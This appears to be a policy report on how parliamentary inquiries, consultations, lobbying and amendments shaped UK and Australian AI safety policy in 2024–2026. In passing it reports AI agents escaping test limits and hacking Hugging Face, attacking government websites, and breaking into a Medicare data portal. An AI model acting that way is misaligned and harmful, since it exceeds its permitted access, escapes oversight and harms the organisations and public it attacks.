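| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete (AISI), Cat Little (Cabinet Office), Alexandra Jones (business department) |

The first panel included people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. Four of the 11 witnesses came from outside both the large AI companies and the government, and all four worked on AI or its risks. At three sessions of the Lords inquiry into language models in 2023, none of the ten witnesses came from an organisation devoted to AI safety.

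The order of the panels may have mattered more than the number of places. The committee put the first panel's evidence straight to the four companies and then questioned officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A company can ignore researchers who ask how it tests a model, but when a committee asks, the company has to answer in public or be seen to avoid the question. The testimony can have this effect even if it leads to no recommendation.

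The next day, Byrne said that the committee had heard warnings of catastrophic risk, found "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were needed, and got senior officials to admit that the government had not decided how or when it would act. In a letter to Byrne three weeks earlier, Narayan had written only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The hearing showed outsiders that the government had no settled plan, or at least none that officials would reveal. However, Byrne was advertising a new inquiry and had an interest in making the hearing sound dramatic.

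Four people had good access to the committee, but access was not open to everyone. The committee began without a general call for written evidence, planning instead to issue separate calls on particular questions and keep the inquiry open while it worked through them. Separate calls let a group concentrate on a precise question, but they also give the committee more control over what it receives. The November report does list published written evidence, so some contributors submitted documents before the committee agreed its text.

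The committee also worked very fast, agreeing the report on 10 November, four weeks after the first hearing. The human rights committee had taken 14 months. A group that heard about the inquiry when it opened had little time to write a submission that could affect its first conclusions. Narayan's letter shows that Byrne had been planning a hearing on AI security since at least mid-September, so the best time for a newcomer to contact the committee was probably before the inquiry officially opened.

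Nothing on record explains why the committee chose these four people. Several had recently been in the news or held jobs that made them obvious choices, and resignations over AI safety were a current story. Their experience suggests that former company staff with first-hand knowledge can be heard when the issue is in the news, but it is a poor guide to whether a lesser-known group would be heard if it asked.

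### How far the recommendations match the evidence

*Guardrails for growth* cites questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 of the committee's oral evidence to support its statement that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Committees number their questions in order through an inquiry, so these early answers probably came from the opening panel. If so, the committee used evidence from former insiders and researchers for one of its central premises.

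The citation doesn't show that the testimony changed anyone's mind. Members had chosen the subject because they were already worried about it, and many others had made the same general point.

The gaps listed in the report also fit the witnesses' backgrounds. One is whistleblower protection, which people who left AI companies over safety would naturally support. The other is what happens to a model before its release, which people who worked inside those companies know about. But the committee had just read about resignations and escaped AI agents, and could easily have identified the same two gaps without a hearing.

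Dated documents show that several of the main ideas were circulating before the first witness spoke. One is a brief by ControlAI, a campaign group that also briefs MPs and peers privately. By April 2025 the group was proposing a licensing regulator that could prohibit certain high-risk capabilities. Another is a letter to Narayan from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Onwurah asked whether reporting requirements for AI incidents were adequate and whether the government was considering legal duties on companies.

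| Idea in the November 2026 report | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Statutory powers over frontier developers | Labour manifesto, 2024 |
| Power to stop dangerous models | ControlAI, by April 2025 |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Onwurah's questions, 4 September 2026 |
| Duty on developers to prevent harm | Joint Committee on Human Rights, 14 September 2026 |
| International agreement during Britain's G20 presidency | Burnham's party conference speech, autumn 2026 |

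The matches in the table are broad ideas, and most have several possible sources. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, for example, also suggested that a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed", though it noted a debate about whether to wait. A committee member who wanted a regulator could have taken the idea from the institute, ControlAI, the human rights committee or the practice in other industries, so none of these groups should claim the proposal as its own achievement.

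ControlAI's brief proposes licensing data centres and cloud providers with more than 10^17 FLOP/s of computing power (a hundred million billion calculations a second), which is distinctive enough to trace. None of the ten gaps is that specific. Broad requests may be easier for a committee to agree on, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whose evidence influenced it.

A note from September 2026 recording what Byrne and the staff expected to recommend would be better evidence. If protection for whistleblowers or controls on internal use appeared only after 13 October, there would be a strong case that they came from the first panel.

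### Other causes of the government's moves

The security incidents of 2026 preceded the inquiry and probably did more than the inquiry to put frontier AI on the agenda. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later reports described agents attacking government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. In response, the government planned a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. Rough recorded these plans in a briefing dated 12 October, the day before the hearing, so the testimony cannot have prompted them.

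The incidents also helped prompt the inquiry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited whistleblower testimony, resignations and warnings from national security officials when it launched the inquiry. Because the inquiry and later government action share a cause, the fact that one followed the other is weak evidence that the inquiry influenced the government. Ministers would probably have announced something on AI that autumn even without it.

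The effects of press coverage are hard to separate from those of the incidents, because most politicians learned of the incidents from the news. According to Breese, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon brought superintelligence to wide public attention. Coverage of the resignation may have helped the committee find witnesses and an audience. It also put pressure on Narayan independently of Parliament.

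Lobbying could have pushed in the other direction. Onwurah complained in the September letter that Matt Clifford, chair of a public research agency and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair. Anthropic's witness in October, Lord Booth-Smith, was a member of the House of Lords. Companies with such people can reach ministers without waiting for an inquiry. But this access does not prove that they persuaded the government to drop the bill, and if Byrne's remark about "disarray" was accurate, the companies did not all want the same thing. Meeting records and the companies' written proposals from early 2025 would be better evidence.

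The best sign that parliamentary scrutiny had an effect in these months is the Prime Minister's appearance on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. Burnham used the hearing to announce the AI cabinet committee and the four guardrails, and asked AISI to publish a letter that afternoon about the growing risks. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The hearing gave the government a deadline for having something to say, which is how anticipated reactions are supposed to work.

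The hearing is less likely to have decided the content of the announcements. Burnham had promised in the autumn to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and develop a global code. More recently, hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and he suspected that AI tools had helped them. These events could have led to the same announcements a week later elsewhere.

Over the same period, the government moved away from the committees' position on a domestic law. In January 2025 ministers agreed that legislation was required. By September 2026 they were keeping their options open, and by December the business secretary was arguing against a law. Two critical reports, a prominent hearing and a series of alarming incidents did not reverse this shift. If the incidents did not lead ministers to legislate within a few months, one more submission from an AI safety group was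 unlikely to do so.

A narrower change may be easier to win because a suitable bill is already going through Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would also cover data centres. Burnham told the chairs that the government would amend the bill to require a review of whether it should cover government services too. The business committee said in October that it would compare the bill's protections with the evidence it heard, including on how companies test their models and report incidents. An amendment on reporting by AI developers would take far less of the government's time than a separate AI bill, though ministers who fear losing access to American models might still object.

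## Case history: AI and social media inquiries in Australia

On 10 November 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a law that would impose mandatory safeguards on frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. The British business secretary argued against a law on frontier AI less than a month later. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended a regulator two weeks after Albanese's announcement. Another committee had asked for an AI law in 2024, but the government had turned away from the idea before Albanese revived it. A third inquiry examined social media while the government was preparing to ban it for under-16s.

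### The 2024 Senate inquiry into AI

The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, after a proposal by David Pocock, an independent senator, according to the business news site SmartCompany. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired it and David Shoebridge of the Greens was his deputy, according to the Australian Cinematographers Society's *Senate report on adopting AI* (2024). Labor had only two of the six seats, so it could not settle the report alone. The Senate extended the committee's deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that it could consider how AI had affected the American election. The committee held six hearings and received 245 submissions, according to its final report (2024).

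Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists contributors including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as well as unions, publishers, universities, government departments and at least four AI safety groups. About a third of the submissions came from people writing in their own names. Of these, 28 are numbered consecutively, including one from Hunter Jay, director of the Sydney AI Safety Space. The consecutive numbering may indicate an organised campaign, or it may only reflect the order in which staff processed the documents.

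Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on AI safety, had previously run workshops across the country and online to help members of the public write their own responses to the industry department's 2023 consultation on AI, according to the charity's *Safe and Responsible AI*.

The submission to the Senate inquiry from Good Ancestors, a charity, focused on a proposal for an Australian AI Safety Institute that would evaluate advanced systems, drive safety research and work with similar bodies abroad. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* reports that the charity also suggested changing biosecurity rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA. Australians for AI Safety sent the committee a joint submission from more than 40 experts asking for the same institute. Its spokesperson, Greg Sadler, was also the chief executive of Good Ancestors.

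Sadler gave evidence on 16 August alongside Soroush Pour, the head of Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests AI models. Shortly before them, Lee Hickin of Microsoft had told the senators that Australia would benefit from joining the international network of safety institutes. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* reports that Pocock, after hearing what Canada and Britain spent on theirs, said, "That seems very doable to me". Microsoft's support probably made the institute harder to dismiss as a demand of campaigners.

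The hearing also led three senators to send questions to Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence, which returned five joint written answers by 30 August. One covered the funding and structure of an institute, and another compared Canadian and European AI legislation. The questions meant the two groups could tailor their research to particular senators. Groups that only send in a submission seldom learn which points interest the members.

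### The Senate committee's recommendations and the government's reply

The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) makes 13 recommendations. The first is to introduce a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy, and the third is to count general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as high-risk. Most of the others deal with workers, copyright and automated decisions, and the report does not recommend a safety institute.

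The committee cited a submission from the charity Good Ancestors in a short passage about catastrophic risk. The citation was for commitments, already public, that Australia had made by signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023.

The charity had more effect on one member. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) quoted Sadler's testimony and recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. This is better evidence of influence than exists for most submissions, though Pocock may have favoured the idea before the hearing.

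The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, thought an AI law should be a last resort, for gaps that changes to existing laws could not fill. The central recommendation therefore lacked the main opposition party's support. Even so, in *Dissenting report*, the senators called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace". The Australian Greens regretted that the committee had not recommended an overarching strategy.

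The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, more than a year past the deadline and after an election. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say whether it accepted or rejected any of them. It in effect refused the proposed AI law, saying that "established laws remain the foundation" of its approach. Much of the rest of the response described work already in progress.

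Hunter Jay, who had written one of the 28 consecutive submissions, sent the government a reply titled *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. He welcomed its decision to set up a safety institute, which he had also recommended, but complained that its response ignored engineered pathogens and the possibility of losing control of advanced AI.

### Mandatory guardrails

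The government had raised the option of an AI law before the Senate committee chose it. In January 2024, two months before the committee existed, the government said it was considering mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, and in February it appointed a temporary group of experts to advise on them. It then published a paper with several options for "mandatory guardrails" and took comments until 4 October, according to an announcement by the Australian Government (2024). The third option was a new AI law for the whole economy, which the committee chose about seven weeks after the consultation closed.

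Its support did not save the proposal. Ed Husic, the industry minister who had run the consultation, concluded that AI needed an economy-wide approach. His successor, Tim Ayres, preferred to rely on existing regulators. Good Ancestors' *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* argued in 2025 that both were partly right, because existing regulators could handle some risks if they had the resources, but general-purpose AI also posed new ones. The National AI Plan of December 2025 followed Ayres's approach, relying on existing laws with targeted changes "where needed", in the words of the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*.

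Someone counting the recommendations in late 2024 might have listed the first as likely to succeed, because the responsible minister was already consulting on it. It failed mainly because a new minister took over, which neither the committee nor its witnesses could control.

The government returned to mandatory rules in November 2026, but in a narrower form. The 2024 proposal covered high-risk uses of AI throughout the economy, while the new standards apply to companies that develop frontier AI. On a generous reading, the standards partly implement the third recommendation, which concerned general-purpose models. But as recently as April 2026 the government had chosen to rely on existing laws, so something other than the recommendation must have changed its position.

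### The AI Safety Institute

The institute had a better outcome than the guardrails, even though the Senate committee's majority never recommended it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Australia joins other countries in promising to "create or expand" AI safety institutes |
| August 2024 | Good Ancestors, Harmony Intelligence and Microsoft support an institute at the Senate hearing |
| November 2024 | The majority report omits the idea, but Pocock recommends it |
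| January 2025 | Good Ancestors makes the case to the Treasury |
| November 2025 | The government announces the institute |
| July 2026 | The institute has recently gained a general manager |

The Australian Government (2025) said the institute would carry out technical assessments, work with other countries on AI safety and publish research. These tasks closely match the three functions that the charity Good Ancestors had proposed. But the match is only weak evidence that the proposal influenced the government, because Good Ancestors had modelled it on the British institute and the government could have done the same.

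Good Ancestors also made its case outside the inquiry. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) presented an Australian AI safety institute to the Treasury as an economic opportunity, arguing that Australians would adopt AI faster if they trusted it. The independent MP Kate Chaney published a discussion paper, *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*. The Senate inquiry may have helped by giving the charity a public record, a parliamentary ally and detailed answers it could reuse elsewhere.

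The international promise of May 2024 is the main rival explanation. It came before Sadler testified, and ministers could not easily disown it. Yet they took 18 months to act on it, so steady pressure may have affected whether and when they did. Ministers announced the institute shortly before publishing a plan that left out the guardrails, which suggests they also wanted something to offer on safety. Briefing papers from the industry department and the Treasury in 2025 might show which argument persuaded them.

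The result was also modest. The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and said it would not be a regulator. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its equivalent and Canada about A$10 million, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions. Britain allocated around A$460 million to its institute in a single spending review. Hill (2025) reported in November that the Australian institute would start work in early 2026, but the following July Fraser (2026) described the appointment of its general manager as recent.

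Pocock's recommendation is a partial exception to the poor record of minority reports. It succeeded, but through a later budget decision rather than a government response agreeing to it.

### Social media and the under-16 law

Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society in May 2024, with a Labor chair. The first item in its terms of reference was the use of age verification to protect children. On 10 September, while the inquiry was still running, Albanese announced that the government would legislate for a minimum age, and on 7 November he said it would be 16. The committee published its final report on 18 November.

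The committee's 12 recommendations included a legal duty of care on platforms, access to data for researchers, and a way for users to reset or turn off the algorithms that choose what they see. The committee also wanted young people to help design the rules that affect them. The government had decided on a ban before the inquiry finished, but the committee did not recommend one or endorse the decision afterwards.

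Pressure for the social media ban came from outside the committee. The opposition leader, Peter Dutton, had promised a ban in June, South Australia had commissioned a draft law, and News Corp's newspapers were campaigning for an age limit. Witnesses who opposed a ban could persuade the committee not to recommend one, but ministers went ahead with it.

The government introduced its bill on 21 November. A separate Senate legislation committee took submissions for about a day, received some 15,000, held one hearing and reported on 26 November. It supported the bill but recommended barring platforms from forcing users to hand over identity documents such as passports. The government added such a safeguard, which the Coalition also wanted, and Parliament passed the bill on 29 November. Like the British committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, this committee got a change to the text of a law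 that ministers had already decided to pass.

Parliament passed the ban, which the joint committee had not recommended, 11 days after the committee's report, but almost two years later it had still not passed the duty of care that the committee did recommend. The government had promised a duty of care in the week before the committee recommended it, so the recommendation did not prompt that promise either. Ministers listed the duty among their AI safety priorities in July 2026, according to a joint statement by the Australian Government, but it was still only a proposal in October.

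### The 2026 joint committee on AI

In a speech on 15 July 2026, Albanese used the social media ban to argue for acting early on AI, asking his audience to imagine the difference if the world had limited social media a decade earlier. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* set out a plan for national AI standards. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate their design, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government had therefore chosen its general direction before Parliament set up a committee on AI.

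Both houses created the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired it, and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam was deputy chair. It had 14 terms of reference and gave the public until 14 September, less than four weeks, to send submissions. *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition hosted by the campaign organisation GetUp, asked for more time. Its author thought it very likely that the two main parties had already agreed the findings, and noted that the committee had only one independent member, Kate Chaney.

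The committee's subject became much more urgent after the inquiry started. In September OpenAI reported that in June one of its AI agents had broken into a web portal holding statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The data were not sensitive, but the government commissioned a rapid review of how it handled such breaches.

#### Questioning the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft appeared at the first hearing, in Sydney on 6 October. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that Anthropic's submission called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and for governments to impose safety obligations. It also asked for copyright exemptions so that the company could train models in Australia. Google, by contrast, argued that existing laws covered AI and that separate Australian rules could isolate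 the country.

Critics thought the questions were too gentle. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian the next day that he was disappointed the committee had not asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, harder questions. Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance wrote in The Point, a website run by the Australia Institute think tank, that MPs had given the companies "free rein to advertise". Newland's larger complaint was that the MPs had not asked about harm AI was already causing, such as sexualised fake images and discrimination in hiring. In the 2024 inquiry, by contrast, Pocock and the Coalition senators had criticised Google, Meta and Amazon for evasive answers.

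Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not sent it the tough questions himself. Duniam's demand did not answer the criticism, since preparing questions is the committee's job, but it implied useful advice for outside groups. A list of precise questions sent to members a week before the hearing might have done more than an article published afterwards.

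The order of witnesses also made hard questioning less likely. Walsh testified two weeks after the companies, whereas the Commons committee that questioned AI companies that month heard from safety researchers first.

Kwon repeated OpenAI's apology for the Medicare breach and told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. His statement of support made it harder for OpenAI to oppose such a rule later, though the company may have been ready to accept one anyway.

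#### The interim letter

The committee sent its early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. Other recommendations covered government data, copyright and a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

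Pocock said the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages. Pocock feared that the government was using the committee for a political purpose. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. Briskey said members had reached consensus on the letter, although not all agreed with the overall approach.

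The marked-up copy is unusually direct evidence of contact between a committee and the government it is supposed to advise. It shows that the prime minister's office knew what the committee would recommend and tried to influence the wording. It does not show which suggestions the committee adopted, and Pocock said the chair had no time to consider changes. Even so, if a government accepts advice that its staff have already approved, its agreement is poor evidence that the committee persuaded it.

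#### The regulator and the final report

Four weeks after the letter, Albanese announced the new regulator. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. Companies that broke the rules would face large penalties.

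Independent evaluation resembles the committee's request for independent experts inside companies, and the letter came first. But on the same day the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, which had also asked it to consider mandatory reporting. News accounts linked the announcement more to the Medicare breach than to the inquiry. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the measures as the government's response to the breach, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported them in the context of growing unease about hacking by AI. The government had been planning standards since July, and the breach probably explains why it made them compulsory for frontier companies. The committee may have shaped some details, or made the policy safer for ministers by showing that the Coalition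 would not attack it.

The committee published its final report about two weeks later, with more than 40 recommendations. One was for an AI safety regulator, and the committee acknowledged that Albanese had already announced mandatory protections, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Under Monk's rules, the committee would not get credit for the regulator, because the government acted before the report appeared. A researcher who treated the October letter as the report could count the recommendation as at least partly accepted.

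The committee also recommended a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. According to Parliament of Australia's *Chair's foreword*, an earlier inquiry into the government's own use of AI had made much the same proposal. If the proposal were adopted, the 2026 committee would therefore deserve only part of the credit.

### Control, speed and earlier decisions

| Inquiry | Membership | Creation to final report | Government position before the final report |
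|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Senate, 2024 | Labor chair, but two of six members | 8 months | Had consulted on mandatory guardrails |
| Social media, joint, 2024 | Labor chair | 6 months | Had announced a ban for under-16s |
| AI, joint, 2026 | Labor chair, Coalition deputy chair, one independent | 3 months | Had announced a frontier AI regulator |

Joint committees did best in Monk's count, and the 2026 committee fits that pattern better than the social media committee does. The government did not wait for the social media committee's report, even though the committee had a Labor chair. Party control seems to have mattered less than whether ministers wanted the policy. Ministers wanted the guardrails in 2024, the government dropped them under a new minister, and no committee recommendation changed either decision.

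Unlike the other two committees, the 2026 committee worked quickly enough to send advice before the government announced its policy. But its speed left outside groups little time to prepare, and the government could comment on the advice before anyone else saw it. The slower Senate inquiry gave Good Ancestors time to appear, answer follow-up questions and win over a senator, but its report came too late to affect the guardrails consultation.

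Copyright will be a better test of the 2026 committee's influence than the regulator, because ministers have not announced a decision on it that the committee could endorse. In April the government said it was not considering an exception for text and data mining, but by October AAP reported that it had been considering an opt-out model for rights holders. The committee wants AI companies to pay creators whose work trains their models and to face penalties if they do not, while Anthropic asked the same inquiry for the opposite.

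## Comparison with other ways of influencing policy

An AI safety group that spends a week on an inquiry could instead use that week to reply to a government consultation, brief members of parliament privately, seek an amendment to a bill, advise the civil service or campaign in public. The table compares these options, with rough estimates of the staff time each takes a small group.

| Route | Who decides | Stage | Staff time | Evidence of effect |
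|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry submission | A committee, then ministers | Any, often before there is a bill | 1–10 days | Good on committees, weak on single submissions |
| Consultation reply | Officials and ministers | After the government has set out options | 1–10 days | Several large American studies |
| Private briefings | Individual members, who can then press ministers | Any | About 7 days per public supporter | Mostly one group's own records |
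| Amendment to a bill | Ministers, or a majority in parliament | While the bill is in parliament | Several weeks | A detailed study of 12 British bills |
| Advising or joining the civil service | Officials and ministers | Before a proposal is public | Months of one person's time | Mostly indirect |
| Public campaign | Ministers and members under pressure | Any, but best before ministers commit themselves | Months, for several people | Large American studies and some British cases |

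### Consultation replies

A consultation reply goes directly to the department making the policy rather than through a committee. But the government has usually narrowed its options by the time it consults, so a reply is better suited to adjusting a proposal than to starting one.

The strongest studies cover American rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses had an important influence on the final rules, and this influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Other commenters had no such influence.

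Businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The result for public interest groups is therefore based on only about 100 comments, too few to show that a good comment from such a group never works.

Businesses may also do better because they send more detail. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic substances. The regulated companies sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, which the EPA had to answer to satisfy the courts. They also dominated the agency's informal meetings. Groups representing the people the rules protected sent only a few general comments.

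The same pattern appears later, when the White House budget office reviews draft rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviews. Rules were more likely to change when only businesses lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. But businesses may choose to lobby on rules they know are open to change.

In comments on American agencies' rules, small requests succeed most often, as they do with select committees. *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. According to the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, agencies agreed with 54% of requests for clarification but fewer than two in five requests for substantive changes. Agencies turned down 65% of requests for stricter rules, which an AI safety group would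 usually want, and 59% of requests for looser ones. An issue was no more likely to succeed if several commenters raised it.

When organisations respond jointly, their variety may matter more than their number. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies were especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. An AI safety group might therefore gain more by replying jointly with an insurer or a professional body than with five similar groups.

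These results may not fully apply to Britain or Australia. A minister planning a bill there depends more on votes in parliament than on surviving a court challenge, so a detailed technical comment may have less influence.

### Private briefings

Members of parliament can't usually change policy themselves, but they can ask questions, sign amendments and press ministers. Hall and Miler describe lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims. The lobbyist does work that these legislators lack the time to do, which makes it easier for them to challenge officials. For example, when the MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, he thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare, according to Westminster Brief.

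ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published an unusually detailed account of its briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in parliament at the start and reached most of the politicians by writing to them without an introduction and following up persistently.

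Of the politicians ControlAI briefed, one in three publicly supported its campaign, which said that AI could cause human extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. Parliamentary staff had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez, who gave the briefings, thought 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

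The campaign then grew faster. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it had held 140 introductory briefings and won more than 100 supporters by February 2026. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Once the campaign had 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that ControlAI had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. About half of the politicians who had not supported the statement before a meeting went on to sign it. Roughly three staff did this work. If each worked 220 days a year, they spent about 880 staff days over 16 months, or seven per supporter. That period starts in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September that year, so the true figure may be nearer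 nine days.

ControlAI assessed its own work, and the later assessment is not independent either. Its writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest at recruiting politicians. But they chose well-known campaigns that had done relatively well, and these campaigns asked politicians for very different commitments.

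The effect of the signatures on policy is much less certain than their number. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

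Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, said it was significant that the new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who would attend Cabinet (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She did not credit the campaign with the appointment. By October 2026 the campaign had won supporters and time for debate through the briefings, but the government had not introduced the binding rules called for in the campaign statement.

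### Amendments to bills

An amendment can put a group's own wording into law, but only if there is a suitable bill and a member willing to propose the amendment. Russell, Gover and colleagues tracked all 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012 and interviewed more than 120 people involved (*Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*).

At first sight, amendments from outside the government almost always fail. Ministers proposed 886 amendments, and Parliament agreed to 95% of them. Other members proposed 3,475, of which only 26 passed and survived, or about 0.7%. (The paper gives this rate as "below 0.01%", which is a slip.)

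But members often withdraw an amendment after a minister promises to bring back a government version. To capture this, Russell and colleagues grouped amendments with the same aim across a bill's stages into "strands". They found that 60% of the government amendments with real policy content followed pressure from other members. Members outside the government started 1,864 strands, and 294 (16%) contributed to some change in policy. The success rate for serious proposals is probably higher, because many opposition amendments are only meant to start a debate or embarrass ministers.

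Cross-party support made a large difference. In 2005–10, 20% of strands with support from more than one party contributed to a change, compared with 7% of those from a single party. In 2010–12 the figures were 33% and 20%, though one bill pushed up the later rates. Some of the gap may be because reasonable proposals attract support from several parties, but members also said they deliberately sought such support. One Conservative frontbencher said the trick in the Lords was to get four names on an amendment, from the three main parties and the independent crossbenchers.

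Russell and colleagues traced 47 strands of government amendments to select committee recommendations. In 13, ministers responded without further pressure. In the other 34, at least one member outside the government proposed an amendment pressing the committee's case. A report can therefore supply the proposal, but someone usually has to press for it during the bill's passage. For instance, when Labour planned a partial ban on smoking in public places, the Commons Health Committee recommended a full one. Its members lobbied for a full ban, the government allowed a free vote, and MPs backed it by a large majority.

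Russell and Gover (2017), in *Legislation at Westminster*, found that pressure groups were important to the opposition, which has few policy experts of its own. They thought it impossible to separate these groups' influence from parliament's, so the 16% does not measure how often outside groups succeed.

ControlAI also helped to draft an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel and 11 other MPs, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, proposed the amendment in March 2026. The Commons had not considered it by early May, according to lgonza. It has cross-party support, but it would grant a much larger power than most successful amendments do.

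### Advising or joining the civil service

Officials start work on a policy long before a committee can examine it. Russell and Gover note that government guidance tells officials to plan possible concessions before a bill is introduced. Someone inside the department, or an expert it trusts, can influence the first draft and the list of concessions. Breese reported in October 2026 that the British government was struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go. Outside advice can be most useful at such times.

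The effect is hard to measure because most of the advice is private. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) argue that research on American lobbying has paid too little attention to insider expertise in the agencies, where most policy decisions are made. Britain's national AI strategy offers one indirect example. The AI Council and a Lords committee had both asked for a strategy, and the government said it was considering one on the AI Council's advice. But governments may choose advisers whose advice they expect to like.

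A secondment, in which an organisation lends an employee to a government department, takes far more staff time than a submission. A year is about 220 staff days, enough for 44 submissions of five days each. The employee also has to serve ministers and can't lobby for the organisation. An organisation that needs its best researcher to criticise the government in public may do better to offer officials occasional technical advice instead.

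### Public campaigns

Public campaigns try to show decision-makers that many people care about an issue. In *Lost in the flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) studied 1,049 campaigns in which organisations got supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments on 22 EPA rules. The agency cited these campaigns less often than other comments. Its final rules generally did not include the changes commenters had requested, especially those requested by campaigns. Balla and colleagues concluded that legal duties mattered more to the agency than political pressure, because campaign comments contained little that the law required it to consider.

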